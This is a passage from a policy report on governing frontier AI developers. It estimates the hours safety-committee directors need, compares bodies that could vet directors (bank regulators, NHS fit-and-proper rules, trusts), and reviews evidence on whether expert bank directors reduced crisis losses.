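Even people who only need to ask sound questions may take a long time to recruit if they have to be independent. Anthropic's oversight trust no longer has an AI safety researcher among its members, so it has been choosing from a much larger pool. It still had an empty seat in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar's departure then opened a second seat, and Stubbs filled only one of the two. The trust may simply be careful, and nobody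 outside it knows how many people turned it down. A law that required expert directors should probably give companies at least a year to find them.

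## How much time the work takes

Most directors have other jobs and typically report spending 25 to 50 working days a year on a large company's board. That may be too little for an expert on a safety committee who has to read the test results for several models in one summer.

### What directors report

Spencer Stuart, which recruits directors, asked them how many hours a year they spent on their most demanding board, including preparation and travel. Those at public companies averaged 321 hours, but only 95 directors, some of them at private companies, answered this part of the survey. A later survey (Spencer Stuart, 2024) found an average of 242 hours at US public companies and 148 at private ones. The public company average was a quarter lower even though the later survey also counted conversations with managers outside meetings, which suggests that neither average is precise. *2025 Inside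 the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the time independent directors spend rose from under 250 hours a year to more than 300 over a decade.

Banks in the euro area have to tell supervisors how much time each new director will spend on the role. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026) covers 4,200 assessments between 2022 and early 2025. Non-executives declared an average of 28 days a year, up from 22.2 in the ECB's 2019 report. At banks with more than €100 billion in assets, the average was 52.7 days. The ECB gives two averages for chairs, 64.2 and 56.9 days, and doesn't explain the difference.

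These figures are promises made by people seeking approval. Directors may have started putting in more time after the ECB published the 2019 averages, or they may have learned how much time to declare.

The final version of *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks* (Walker, 2009), which advised the UK government on bank boards after the financial crisis, put the usual time commitment at about 25 days a year. It recommended that several non-executives at each major bank give at least 30 to 36 days, and that the chair give around two-thirds of their working time. Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager had objected to a fixed minimum, and the company secretaries' institute had feared that companies would stop letting their own executives join other boards, so Walker applied the minimum to only some of the directors.

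The table converts hours and days at eight hours a day.

| Group | Hours a year | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public company directors, earlier Spencer Stuart survey | 321 | 40 |
| US public company directors, 2024 survey | 242 | 30 |
| US private company directors, 2024 survey | 148 | 19 |
| Euro-area bank non-executives, average | 224 | 28 |
| Euro-area bank non-executives, banks above €100 billion | 422 | 53 |
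| Walker's minimum for several directors of a major UK bank | 240–288 | 30–36 |

### Limits on the number of boards

Article 91 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive limits a director of a significant bank to either one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones. Supervisors can allow one more non-executive post.

The counting rules allow directors to hold more posts than this limit suggests. All directorships within one corporate group count as one, as do all directorships at companies outside the group in which the bank holds a large stake. Posts at charities and other non-commercial organisations do not count, though EBA and ESMA's *Draft Joint Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability of Members* (2026) tell banks to consider them when judging whether a director has enough time. The ECB found that 1.3% of non-executives held more than 15 directorships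 in total.

In the United States, pressure to limit board seats comes from proxy advisers, firms that advise investors on how to vote. Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart August 2026* (2026) reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) considers directors overcommitted if they sit on more than five public company boards, or more than three in total if they are the chief executive of a public company. ISS counts a listed subsidiary as a separate board, whereas the EU counts the whole group once. Mayberry's *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (2025) reports that investor support for overcommitted directors rose, although fewer directors had large outside commitments.

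An ordinary full-time job does not count toward either limit. A professor who heads a university department and serves on one board uses one place under either rule, or possibly none under the EU rule if the board is that of a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation.

### Do busy directors do worse?

Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani (2006) studied 508 large US companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards had market-to-book ratios about 4% lower and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. These are correlations, and companies with weak governance may attract busy directors.

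Roie Hauser (2018) studied mergers that abolished an entire board. Profitability and market value rose at the other companies those directors served. The directors had lost their seats for reasons unrelated to those companies, so the gains probably came from the directors' extra time.

Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan (2013) found the opposite at newly public companies, where busy boards were associated with higher company value. They argue that young companies benefit from the advice and contacts of directors who sit on many boards. The benefit was smallest at the largest, most established companies, which probably need monitoring more than advice.

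The first two studies are more relevant to a safety committee than the third, although Anthropic's recent listing makes the third seem a closer fit. The committee's main work is monitoring, and advice on how to raise money or find customers does not help it judge a model. All three studies measured the effect on stockholders, not safety.

### A time budget for a safety committee

Anthropic announced four models between 24 July and 28 September 2026: Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Suppose that a committee reviewed each of them before release and that one serious incident occurred in the same period. Apart from the number of models, every figure in this table is an assumption or follows from one:

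| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading safety reports | 200 pages for each model, at 20 pages an hour | 40 |
| Questioning staff and outside evaluators | 3 hours for each model | 12 |
| Committee meetings on releases | One 3-hour meeting for each model | 12 |
| One serious incident | Four 3-hour meetings, with 28 hours of reading and calls | 40 |
| Total | | 104 |

The page count is meant to be typical of a recent report on a major model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages long, and the company's reports have generally grown longer since. Directors may also get a shorter summary or unpublished internal results.

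At the surveyed rate of 242 to 321 hours a year, a public company director would spend 44 to 58 hours on all board business over the same 66 days. The safety work alone would take about twice as long, and Anthropic's directors were also preparing to list the company's shares during that time.

That summer may have been unusually busy, so an annual budget needs a separate assumption about the number of releases. This one uses 12, at 16 hours each:

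| Work over a year | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | The 2024 survey's 242 hours, less an assumed 5 hours a month for committees | 180 |
| Release reviews | Assumed: 12 releases | 192 |
| One serious incident | Assumed, as above | 40 |
| Other safety committee meetings | Assumed: four, at 6 hours each with preparation | 24 |
| Training and briefings | Assumed: three days | 24 |
| Total | | 460 |

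The total is about 58 days, or 1.4 to 1.9 times the public company averages. That is slightly more than the 53 days that non-executives at the largest euro-area banks declare, so the workload is heavy but has a close precedent.

Changing the assumptions has these effects:

| Change | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Directors read only a 30-page summary of each report | 358 |
| Directors read 10 pages an hour | 580 |
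| Releases continue at the summer's pace, about 17 a year | 540 |
| Three serious incidents occur | 540 |
| Slow reading, 17 releases and three incidents | 790 |

The Central Bank of Ireland counts about 2,000 hours as one person's working year. On that basis, a seat on the safety committee takes a little under a quarter of a person's working time, and about two-fifths in the heaviest case, so members don't need to work full-time just to read the reports and attend the meetings.

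The work arrives in bursts, a bigger problem that the annual total doesn't show. Anthropic announced Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 six days apart. On these assumptions, reviewing both would take 32 hours, and an incident in the same fortnight would bring the total to 72. EBA and ESMA expect bank directors to have time in reserve for a crisis, and an AI developer should expect the same of its directors.

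A company can let directors spread out their reading by sending reports earlier. A director with two free hours each working day would need about seven working days to read one report and question the staff. A committee could therefore refuse to vote on a release until its members have had the full results for seven working days, unless the release is an urgent security fix.

### Directors' and trustees' other jobs

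Several people who oversee safety at OpenAI and Anthropic already have demanding jobs. The table covers members of the two safety committees and Anthropic's trustees who have another major post. Kolter's entry dates from August 2024, when OpenAI announced his appointment.

| Person | Oversight role | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Chair of OpenAI's SSC | Professor and department head at Carnegie Mellon; chief expert at Bosch; chief technical adviser to Gray Swan |
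| Paul Christiano | SSC member | Senior technical adviser at CAISI; head of the Alignment Research Center |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Chief executive of Novartis |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of Anthropic's LTBT | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | LTBT trustee | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Chris Stubbs | LTBT trustee | Professor at Harvard |

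Chris Liddell, the other member of Anthropic's committee, seems to have more time. In February 2026 Anthropic listed no full-time job for him, but it listed board seats at Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Council on Foreign Relations, and the chairmanship of a New Zealand environmental foundation.

Judging by these posts alone, all seven people would probably comply with the EU's limit, because university jobs are not directorships, several of the organisations are nonprofits, and a chief executive is allowed two outside seats. Yet the chief executive of a global drug company probably has less spare time than someone with four undemanding board seats. The trustees' outside jobs matter less, because choosing directors does not require them to read every safety report.

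These lists do not prove that anyone neglects the work. Kolter may have given up some of his posts, and a specialist can read a safety report much faster than a newcomer. The companies could answer the question by publishing each member's attendance and hours.

### Ways to find the time

Limiting directors' hours would be more useful than limiting how many posts they hold. The Central Bank of Ireland tells directors to count all their professional commitments, including ordinary jobs, against the 2,000 hours. Someone with a full-time job who added 460 hours of board work would average 10.7 hours a day over 230 working days. Some people work that much, but they have little time left for an emergency.

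A strict limit would exclude some of the few independent experts who might serve. A vetting body could instead ask candidates to reduce their existing work before they start. For example, a university could release a professor from teaching for a quarter of the year.

Analysts working for the committee would save directors some time, but their greater benefit might be better decisions. Walker wanted bank boards to give non-executives dedicated support, though some banks worried that this would compete with the company secretary's staff. If an analyst's memo cut a director's reading from ten hours to four for each model, the annual time budget would fall from 460 hours to 388. Two analysts could also spend about 4,000 hours a year examining the raw results, which no part-time director could do. The committee should hire and pay the analysts itself, as with outside advisers, and at least one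 director would still need to read some full reports to check their work.

Higher pay would do less. Directors of the largest US companies typically earn over $300,000 a year in cash and shares, or around $1,000 an hour based on the surveyed hours. The NACD's *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026) reports that median pay across public companies rose slightly in 2025. More money could persuade a professor to take unpaid leave, but it would hardly matter to the chief executive of Novartis.

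A company that raised its directors' pay sharply would also have to justify it, and a record of the hours they worked would be a good way to do so. According to White & Case's *Proxy Advisory Firm Policy Updates* (2026), ISS may now recommend votes against the responsible directors in the first year it finds pay unreasonable; it previously waited for a second year.

Full-time directors could attend the safety team's meetings, read transcripts of tests and interview staff who resign. They would learn things that managers leave out of their summaries, and they would be available when an incident occurred.

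The main objection to full-time directors is that they would become less independent. Sikora warns that directors' hours can rise only so far before people question their independence. Someone who spends every day with the staff may come to share their outlook and their wish to release the model. If the seat is also the director's only source of income, losing it becomes much more costly. At $1,000 an hour, a full-time director would earn $2 million a year, far more than almost any university would pay. Nasdaq's limit on payments to independent directors would not apply, because it excludes fees for board service.

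Walker rejected full-time non-executives for UK banks partly because it is hard to work full-time at a company without becoming an executive. He worried even more that their constant presence and challenge would stop managers from carrying out the agreed strategy. The second concern matters less at OpenAI, where the SSC is supposed to be able to stop managers from releasing a model. Walker also offered no evidence from companies that had tried full-time non-executives.

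The objection about independence is serious, but its strength depends largely on who pays and reappoints the director. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps full-time inspectors at nuclear plants, but it pays them itself and limits how long they can stay at one site. An AI developer could have a full-time chair for its safety committee, since the chair has the most to do, and adopt similar safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust could set the chair's salary and pay it from money that managers cannot withhold. With a single fixed term, the chair would never have to seek reappointment, and a salary close to a senior professor's would make the job easier to give up. The other members could stay part-time, with help from the analysts.

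## Who should vet the directors

The bodies that know most about AI models have little power over who joins a developer's board. Government testers cannot reject a director who would ignore a dangerous capability they found, while a founder with most of the shareholder votes can appoint almost anyone. A good vetting body would understand AI models, have the power to reject directors, and not be easily controlled by the company or the government.

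### Seven possible vetting bodies

The table compares seven options for who should vet directors. The purpose trust is a body like Anthropic's LTBT, which serves a stated purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. The technical institutes are government bodies that test AI models, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Vetting body | What it knows | What it can compel | Whom it answers to | How others could capture it |
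|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating committee | The board's gaps and the candidates' careers | It can refuse to nominate | The full board and stockholders | The chief executive suggests or discourages candidates |
| Stockholders | What the company publishes | They can vote a director down if they have enough votes | Their own investors | Founders hold the votes, or investors want faster growth |
| Purpose trust | What the company tells it | It can elect and remove its own directors | Mainly its own members | It relies on the company for information and picks like-minded successors |
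| State attorney general | Charity and company law | Documents and, through lawsuits, changes | Voters | The state wants to keep a large employer |
| Federal AI regulator (none exists) | A lot, if it inspects companies | Whatever Congress allows | The president and Congress | Political pressure, or staff who want jobs in the industry |
| Technical institute | How models perform in tests | Nothing at present | A government department | It needs the companies' models and expertise |
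| Licensed private body | A lot, if it hires specialists | It can withhold a certificate | The government that licenses it | Developers pay it and can switch to an easier competitor |

A nominating committee knows what the board lacks, and its members have to work with whomever they choose. But the committee is least reliable at companies with dominant founders, which need vetting most. Public stockholders can do little at those companies either.

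The LTBT has power over directors but depends on Anthropic for information. In 2023 the company's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees could request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but that Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough could enforce the trust. This makes the trustees accountable, but to stockholders who profit from the company's growth.

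State attorneys general have legal power but would have to hire people with technical knowledge. When Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, she retained outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. These were sensible choices for reviewing a transaction, but neither would be an obvious judge of whether a director can understand a model evaluation.

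CAISI has the opposite problem. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it evaluated. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. If CAISI wrote the syllabus for directors, it would probably have to consult the same companies.

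Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks oversight should cover a whole company, including its internal processes, so a certifier could reasonably examine directors too. Competition among certifiers might produce better tests, but developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government supervising the certifiers well.

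### Approval, objection and removal

A vetting body's power also depends on when it can act:

- Under **prior approval**, the company bears the cost of any delay, because the seat stays empty.
- Under **notice with a right to object**, the director can start once a deadline passes, so a slow vetting body loses its chance.
- Under **removal afterwards**, the director serves until someone proves a case.

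Removing a director after appointment can be slow. *School rules are imposed on FE's errant teachers* (Patel, 2026) reports that cases at England's Teaching Regulation Agency, which bans teachers for serious misconduct, took an average of 113 weeks in 2023, against a target of 52. A developer that released 12 models a year would release about 26 in that time. Removal is still useful against dishonesty, which is often discovered only after an appointment.

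The United States uses notice with a right to object for directors of troubled banks. Congress created the procedure in section 914 of the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and OCC's *Changes in Directors and Senior Executive Officers* (2019) sets out how it applies the law:

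- A bank must give notice if it has one of the two worst supervisory ratings or too little capital. A bank under a formal order must normally do so too, and the OCC can require notice from others.
- The bank files at least 90 days before the director starts. The file normally includes fingerprints, a financial report and permission to check tax records.
- The OCC has 90 days from receiving a complete file to object on grounds of competence, experience, character or integrity. It can also attach enforceable conditions.
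- If it objects, it should name the ground and explain the decision. The bank or the candidate then has 15 days to appeal to the Comptroller or to an official who took no part in the decision.

A favourable letter from the OCC states its "intent not to disapprove" a director rather than giving formal approval, which leaves the bank responsible for its choice. The OCC also lets a new director start immediately if shareholders elected them without management's proposal, as long as the bank files within seven days. This exception stops managers from using the waiting period to keep out a critic. An AI law could make the same exception for a director whom the LTBT elected over the founders' objections.

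The notice requirement used to cover more banks. An early bulletin from the Office of Thrift Supervision also applied it to savings associations that had been chartered or had changed owners in the previous two years. Congress changed the criteria in 1996, and the current text of the law, as reproduced by GovInfo, no longer lists either group.

The AI equivalent of a troubled bank might be a developer that broke its own safety framework, reported a serious incident late or left an outside evaluator's warning unanswered. Legislators should define these triggers precisely, or officials could declare a company troubled because they dislike it.

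Waiting for trouble is riskier with AI than with banking, where deposit insurance limits the harm to customers from a single failure. The first serious failure of an AI model could be the one the board should have prevented. It would therefore be better to require notice of every appointment to a committee that can stop a release, and to extend the requirement to the whole board after a trigger.

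### How England's health service vets its directors

About 3,000 directors sat on the boards of England's 229 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in 2018. The trusts run hospitals and other services, and each appoints its own directors. After an inquiry into appalling care at Mid Staffordshire, the government promised that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects trusts, would be able to bar unfit directors. The regulation that took effect in November 2014 required directors to be competent and of good character, but it left the trusts to judge whether they were and did not give the CQC the power to bar them.

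After another failure, at Liverpool Community Health NHS Trust, the government asked the barrister Tom Kark to review the test. *A review of the Fit and Proper Person Test* (Kark and Russell, 2019) found that trusts checked for bankruptcies and criminal convictions fairly carefully but checked competence much less carefully. The regulation set no criteria for competence, so the standard fell when a trust badly needed to fill a post. References often revealed little, and settlement agreements could hide why a director had left. Some directors who had committed serious misconduct moved on to other senior NHS jobs.

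The CQC checked how a trust had decided that a director was fit, but not whether the director was fit. A trust could therefore satisfy the inspectors by keeping good records, even if the director was incompetent. Kark told MPs that when he started he asked for a list of the directors, and was told that the government did not have one (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019).

Kark and Russell nevertheless recommended that trusts keep the job. They feared that if a regulator took over, boards would feel less responsible for their own appointments. They also thought a higher standard would make recruitment harder, at a time when 37% of trusts in one survey had at least one vacant executive board post. Rosie Cooper, an MP on the committee, objected that in Liverpool the employer itself had been at fault. Kark replied that most experienced regulators would say regulation cannot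 change a culture.

Cooper's objection seems right for the worst boards, which are the main reason to have a test. Kark's concern about responsibility is also plausible, since a company whose director has passed an official interview can blame the interviewer. The OCC's procedure addresses both fairly well, because the bank chooses the director and the OCC can block the choice.

Kark and Russell made five main recommendations. NHS England's *Appendix 1 recommendations from the Kark Review 2019* gives the government's response:

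| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Set standards of competence for directors and offer training | Accepted |
| Create a central database of directors' qualifications and history | Accepted |
| Require a full reference for each director | Accepted |
| Extend the test to organisations that commission care and to other national bodies | Accepted |
| Create a power to bar directors for serious misconduct | Not accepted |

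The last recommendation was meant to distinguish directors who needed training from those whose serious misconduct warranted a ban after a fair hearing. Andrew Davidson, in an article published with the law firm Hempsons, argued that trusts had more difficulty judging character than competence. Vague criteria can make character hard to judge, and they can also make competence easy to judge by setting a standard that almost anyone can meet.

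The government changed its mind about barring in July 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Leading the NHS* (2025) announced that the Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates 15 professions, would be able to bar board directors and the managers who report to them. In the consultation, 92% of all respondents and 79% of the managers who replied wanted some regulation of managers. The government rejected a full register of qualified managers, partly because educational requirements might deter non-executives. It expected the barring scheme to cost £5–10 million to set up and no more than £2.75 million a year to run. The running cost assumes about 25,000 managers, which is more than the government decided to cover at first.

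For more than a decade after promising to bar unfit NHS directors, the government relied on employers' own checks. In November 2025 a minister promised legislation within the current Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), and NHS Employers expected a formal consultation in late 2026.

AI developers would have at least as much reason as NHS trusts to lower the standard, because there are so few independent experts. Developers that vet their own directors should therefore have to use criteria written by someone else, and an outsider should be able to examine the director as well as the file.

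### Political control

A government that approves directors can keep its critics off boards. Even without that power, President Trump has tried to influence who runs technology companies. In August 2025 he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business links to China. Tan kept his job, and later that month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. In September Trump called on Microsoft to dismiss Lisa Monaco, an executive who had been deputy attorney general under President Biden.

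The government also buys these companies' products. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials might not welcome a candidate who wanted to restrict military uses of AI, even a very well qualified one. They could reject the candidate for lacking national security experience, and it would be hard to prove that this was a pretext.

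Some governments want more ministerial control over company directors in general. Mondaq's *Insolvency* describes a UK proposal to let a minister, instead of the courts, disqualify directors, who could then appeal to an independent tribunal.

Section 914 provides the usual safeguards against abuse, which are published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, but it still leaves officials a lot of discretion. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, an agency must object if a candidate's competence, experience, character or integrity indicates that the appointment would not be "in the best interests of the public". The OCC's letter should not identify an outside source of damaging information, and the appeal stays within the agency.

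An AI law should allow objections to a candidate on narrower grounds, such as too little technical competence or time, conflicts of interest, and proven misconduct. It should rule out objections based on the candidate's opinions about AI policy and allow an appeal to a court.

These protections help only candidates whom a company nominates. A developer that hopes for a government contract may never nominate a critic of the government, and it may quietly withdraw one after an official calls. Requiring the vetting body to publish the number of withdrawals would help a little. Having several institutions each appoint some of the body's members would help more. Fixed terms may not be enough to protect those members, since Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 before their terms ended.

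Trustees who choose their own successors are harder for a government to control, but there may be nobody who can correct them. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that an oversight body must control its own membership. They belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about users' posts, so they are defending an arrangement they work under. Their rule prevents a company from packing the body with allies. But if the members come to share the founders' outlook, they will probably choose successors who share it too.

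Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the LTBT for operating in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is not public. They would prefer fixed, staggered terms to the current one-year terms, with removal only for cause, and they want published reasons for decisions. Short terms are a particular weakness because the other trustees can drop a dissenter within a year without giving a reason. If the LTBT published its reasons for each appointment and let an outside body choose one or two trustees, it would be easier to correct without giving the government a veto.

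### Legal obstacles in the United States

California is home to several frontier developers, but it would have trouble setting qualifications for the directors of Delaware companies because the internal affairs doctrine leaves such questions to the state of incorporation.

California tried something similar in 2018, when it required listed companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, even if they were incorporated elsewhere. A state court struck down the law in 2022 because it violated California's guarantee of equal protection. A requirement for AI expertise would avoid that problem, but a company incorporated in Delaware could still argue that only Delaware may decide who is qualified to sit on its board.

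Congress can override state company law, as it did for banks in section 914. But a national bank also needs a charter, to which its supervisor can attach conditions. According to an older OCC booklet, the agency normally granted a charter on the condition that it would review new directors during the bank's first two years. Without a licence for AI developers, an agency could not impose a similar condition in this way.

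Legislators could use other benefits as leverage, but each has a drawback:

- **Government contracts.** A requirement to pass vetting before selling to the government would reach most large developers, but it would give a major customer influence over their boards.
- **Protection from lawsuits.** Ball's proposal would work without a licence, but a developer that disliked the conditions could decline.
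- **Stock exchange rules.** These could cover Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but not OpenAI until it listed its shares. In December 2024 a federal appeals court also struck down Nasdaq's rule on disclosing board diversity because it had too little connection with the purposes of securities law. A rule on expertise in a company's main risk would probably be easier to defend.

Congress might also take the matter away from the states. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan warns that litigation will settle what that phrase means if Congress does not define it. A Delaware requirement for AI expertise on boards could easily become part of that dispute.

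### Using bodies that exist or are planned

Two California bills would create bodies with some of the knowledge needed to vet directors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Neither bill, as introduced, gave these bodies a say over who sits on a board.

An organisation designated under a law like SB 813 would be better suited to vetting directors, because it could make the board's competence part of its standard and refuse to certify a company that fell short. A register of auditors could help a vetting body find examiners, but enrolment would not prove their competence.

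The body set up after the White House accord of September 2026 would be a poor choice to vet directors. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore the body's objection to a director unless Congress gave that objection legal force. If Congress did, a body close to the president would have influence over the boards of companies that sell to the government.

Dividing the work would be better. The company, the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation would still choose directors and be responsible for the choice. For each seat on a committee that can stop a release, whichever body makes the choice would notify a small panel of specialists appointed by several institutions. The panel would examine the candidate on a realistic evaluation report and publish its opinion. A public agency would then have 30 days to object on narrow grounds, and the candidate could appeal to a court.

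If members served for three years, five developers with three-member committees would produce about five notices a year, so the panel could examine each candidate thoroughly at little cost. Before any legislature acted, a Delaware company could try the arrangement by making a favourable opinion from the panel a qualification in its bylaws. The company could repeal that bylaw, so the panel would have real power only if repeal required the consent of someone outside management, such as the LTBT.

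## Whether required expertise improves oversight or only adds credentials

Vetting directors for expertise is worthwhile only if the vetted directors oversee a company better than those it would have chosen without vetting. Most research instead compares companies with and without expert directors, and nearly all of those companies chose their directors freely.

### Why comparing companies can mislead

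Suppose there are 100 companies, half of them careful and half careless. Over ten years, 10% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones have a serious failure. Expert directors make no difference to these rates, but 40 of the 50 careful companies have one, compared with 10 of the 50 careless companies.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
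| With an expert director | 40 | 10 | 7 | 14% |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 13 | 26% |
| All companies, once a law requires an expert | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% |

In the first two rows, companies with experts failed about half as often as those without. This difference reflects selection bias, because the companies that choose experts already differ from the rest. A law requiring every company to appoint an expert would leave the number of failures unchanged at 20.

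The bias can also make experts look harmful. Companies may recruit them because their business is dangerous or because they have just had a scare. If 40 of the careless companies had experts and only 10 of the careful ones did, the experts would appear to nearly double the failure rate.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying changes that companies did not choose, such as a law that applies only to companies above a certain size. Few such changes have affected directors' expertise, so most of the evidence comes from changes that companies chose, and is weaker as a result.

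### Bank boards in the financial crisis

The main study in favour of expert directors is Hau and Thum's *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009). It covers the 29 German banks with more than €40 billion in assets and 593 members of their supervisory boards. Hau and Thum gave each member a point for each of 14 biographical facts: three about education, six about experience in finance and five about management. They then compared the boards' average scores with losses between early 2007 and autumn 2008 at the 25 banks whose losses they could establish.

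Banks whose boards had more finance experience had smaller losses relative to their assets. The estimate implies that one standard deviation more finance experience was associated with losses about 37% smaller. (Hau and Thum give 46%, because they read a change in a logarithm directly as a percentage.) Education and management experience had no statistically significant relationship with losses.

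Much of this pattern corresponds to whether a bank was state-owned or private. Adjusted for size, state-owned banks lost about three times as much as private ones, and politicians and officials held many of their board seats. Among the owners' representatives, 20.9% at private banks had worked in US financial markets, compared with 2.6% at state-owned banks.

Reckless chief executives might have chosen weak boards, in which case their recklessness could explain both the weak boards and the losses. To rule this out, Hau and Thum used only the part of board competence that they could predict from state ownership and the share of political appointees, since a chief executive controls neither. The result held. But this method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board, which is doubtful. Observers they cite thought that the state-owned banks lacked a profitable business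 and bought risky assets to compensate. Hau and Thum suggest that weak boards may also have caused the lack of a profitable business, but 25 banks are too few to settle this.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the financial crisis, but did much worse during it.

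An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with at least $1 billion in assets. Directors counted as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. Two of JPMorgan Chase's 12 independent directors were experts. Large banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses.

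Selection could also explain this result, since a bank that wanted to take risks might recruit directors who understood them. Minton and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that such banks might have done even worse without their experts. In a 2012 draft, Minton, Taillard and Williamson reported that their findings were not due to powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve their plans. That addresses one kind of selection, but the whole board may have wanted more risk.

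German studies also disagree with each other. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied small German banks and found that more expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance. They suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

| Study | Sample | What counted as expertise | Result where boards had more of it |
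|---|---|---|---|
| Hau and Thum | 25 large German banks, 2007–2008 | Work in banking and financial markets | Smaller crisis losses |
| Minton and colleagues | US bank holding companies, before and during the crisis | Financial expertise among independent directors | More risk before the crisis, worse performance in it |
| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | Financial expertise of supervisory board members | More risk, no better performance |

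*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) reviewed 15 years of later research and concluded that most studies link competent boards to better results, but its table leaves out the studies by Minton and colleagues and by Froneberg and colleagues, whose findings are among the least favourable to expert directors.

Some studies in the table also complicate the case for a requirement. At 20 Chinese banks, directors' experience in financial markets was associated with better performance, but their formal education was associated with worse performance. At 479 US banks, financial experience gained inside the bank was associated with better results in the crisis, while the effect of experience gained elsewhere was unclear. If the US finding is right, what directors learn about their own company over several years may matter more than what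 they knew when they joined, and a test before appointment cannot measure that later learning.

### Expertise and shareholders' appetite for risk

Both main studies could be right. A bank might have $100 billion in assets, funded by $95 billion in government-insured deposits and $5 billion from shareholders. It can follow a safe strategy that earns $1 billion every year, or a risky one that earns $3 billion in nine years out of ten and loses $25 billion in the tenth. In the bad year, the shareholders lose their $5 billion and the government covers the other $20 billion.

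| Average result per year | Safe strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| Government | $0 | –$2.0 billion |
| Both together | +$1.0 billion | +$0.2 billion |

A director who understands these figures and wants to serve the shareholders will vote for the risky strategy, while one who doesn't understand them might block it out of caution, or approve something worse because the chief executive sounds confident. Expertise could therefore prevent blunders at a badly run bank and encourage calculated gambles at a well-run one. Minton and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their own results. It is plausible but unproven, partly because Hau and Thum added up write-downs, while Minton and colleagues looked largely at share prices.

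An AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position. If someone used its model to cause a disaster, the shareholders could lose their investment, but other people would bear the rest of the harm. An expert director who put shareholders first might help the company release more powerful models with more confidence. Members of OpenAI's SSC must ignore profit on safety questions, whereas Anthropic's directors may weigh it, so the same expert could properly vote for a release at one company and against it at the other. A law that required expertise without specifying whose interests the expert must protect might increase the risk to the public.

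### What happened when laws required expertise

Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to oversee management. BaFin, the national financial supervisor, can check members' qualifications. When Hau and colleagues scored the boards again in 2023, mergers and closures had reduced the 29 banks to 17. Most boards had improved only slightly. The banks' ranking had hardly changed, and public banks were still well behind private ones in finance and management experience.

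Hau and colleagues conclude that the law has had little effect, and they blame a vague standard that gives BaFin no real power to reject weak candidates. BaFin has rejected very few since 2010. But there is no comparison group, so the boards might have become worse without the law. Since late 2014, the European Central Bank has had the final say on directors at most of these banks, so the disappointing scores are also evidence against its more detailed assessment.

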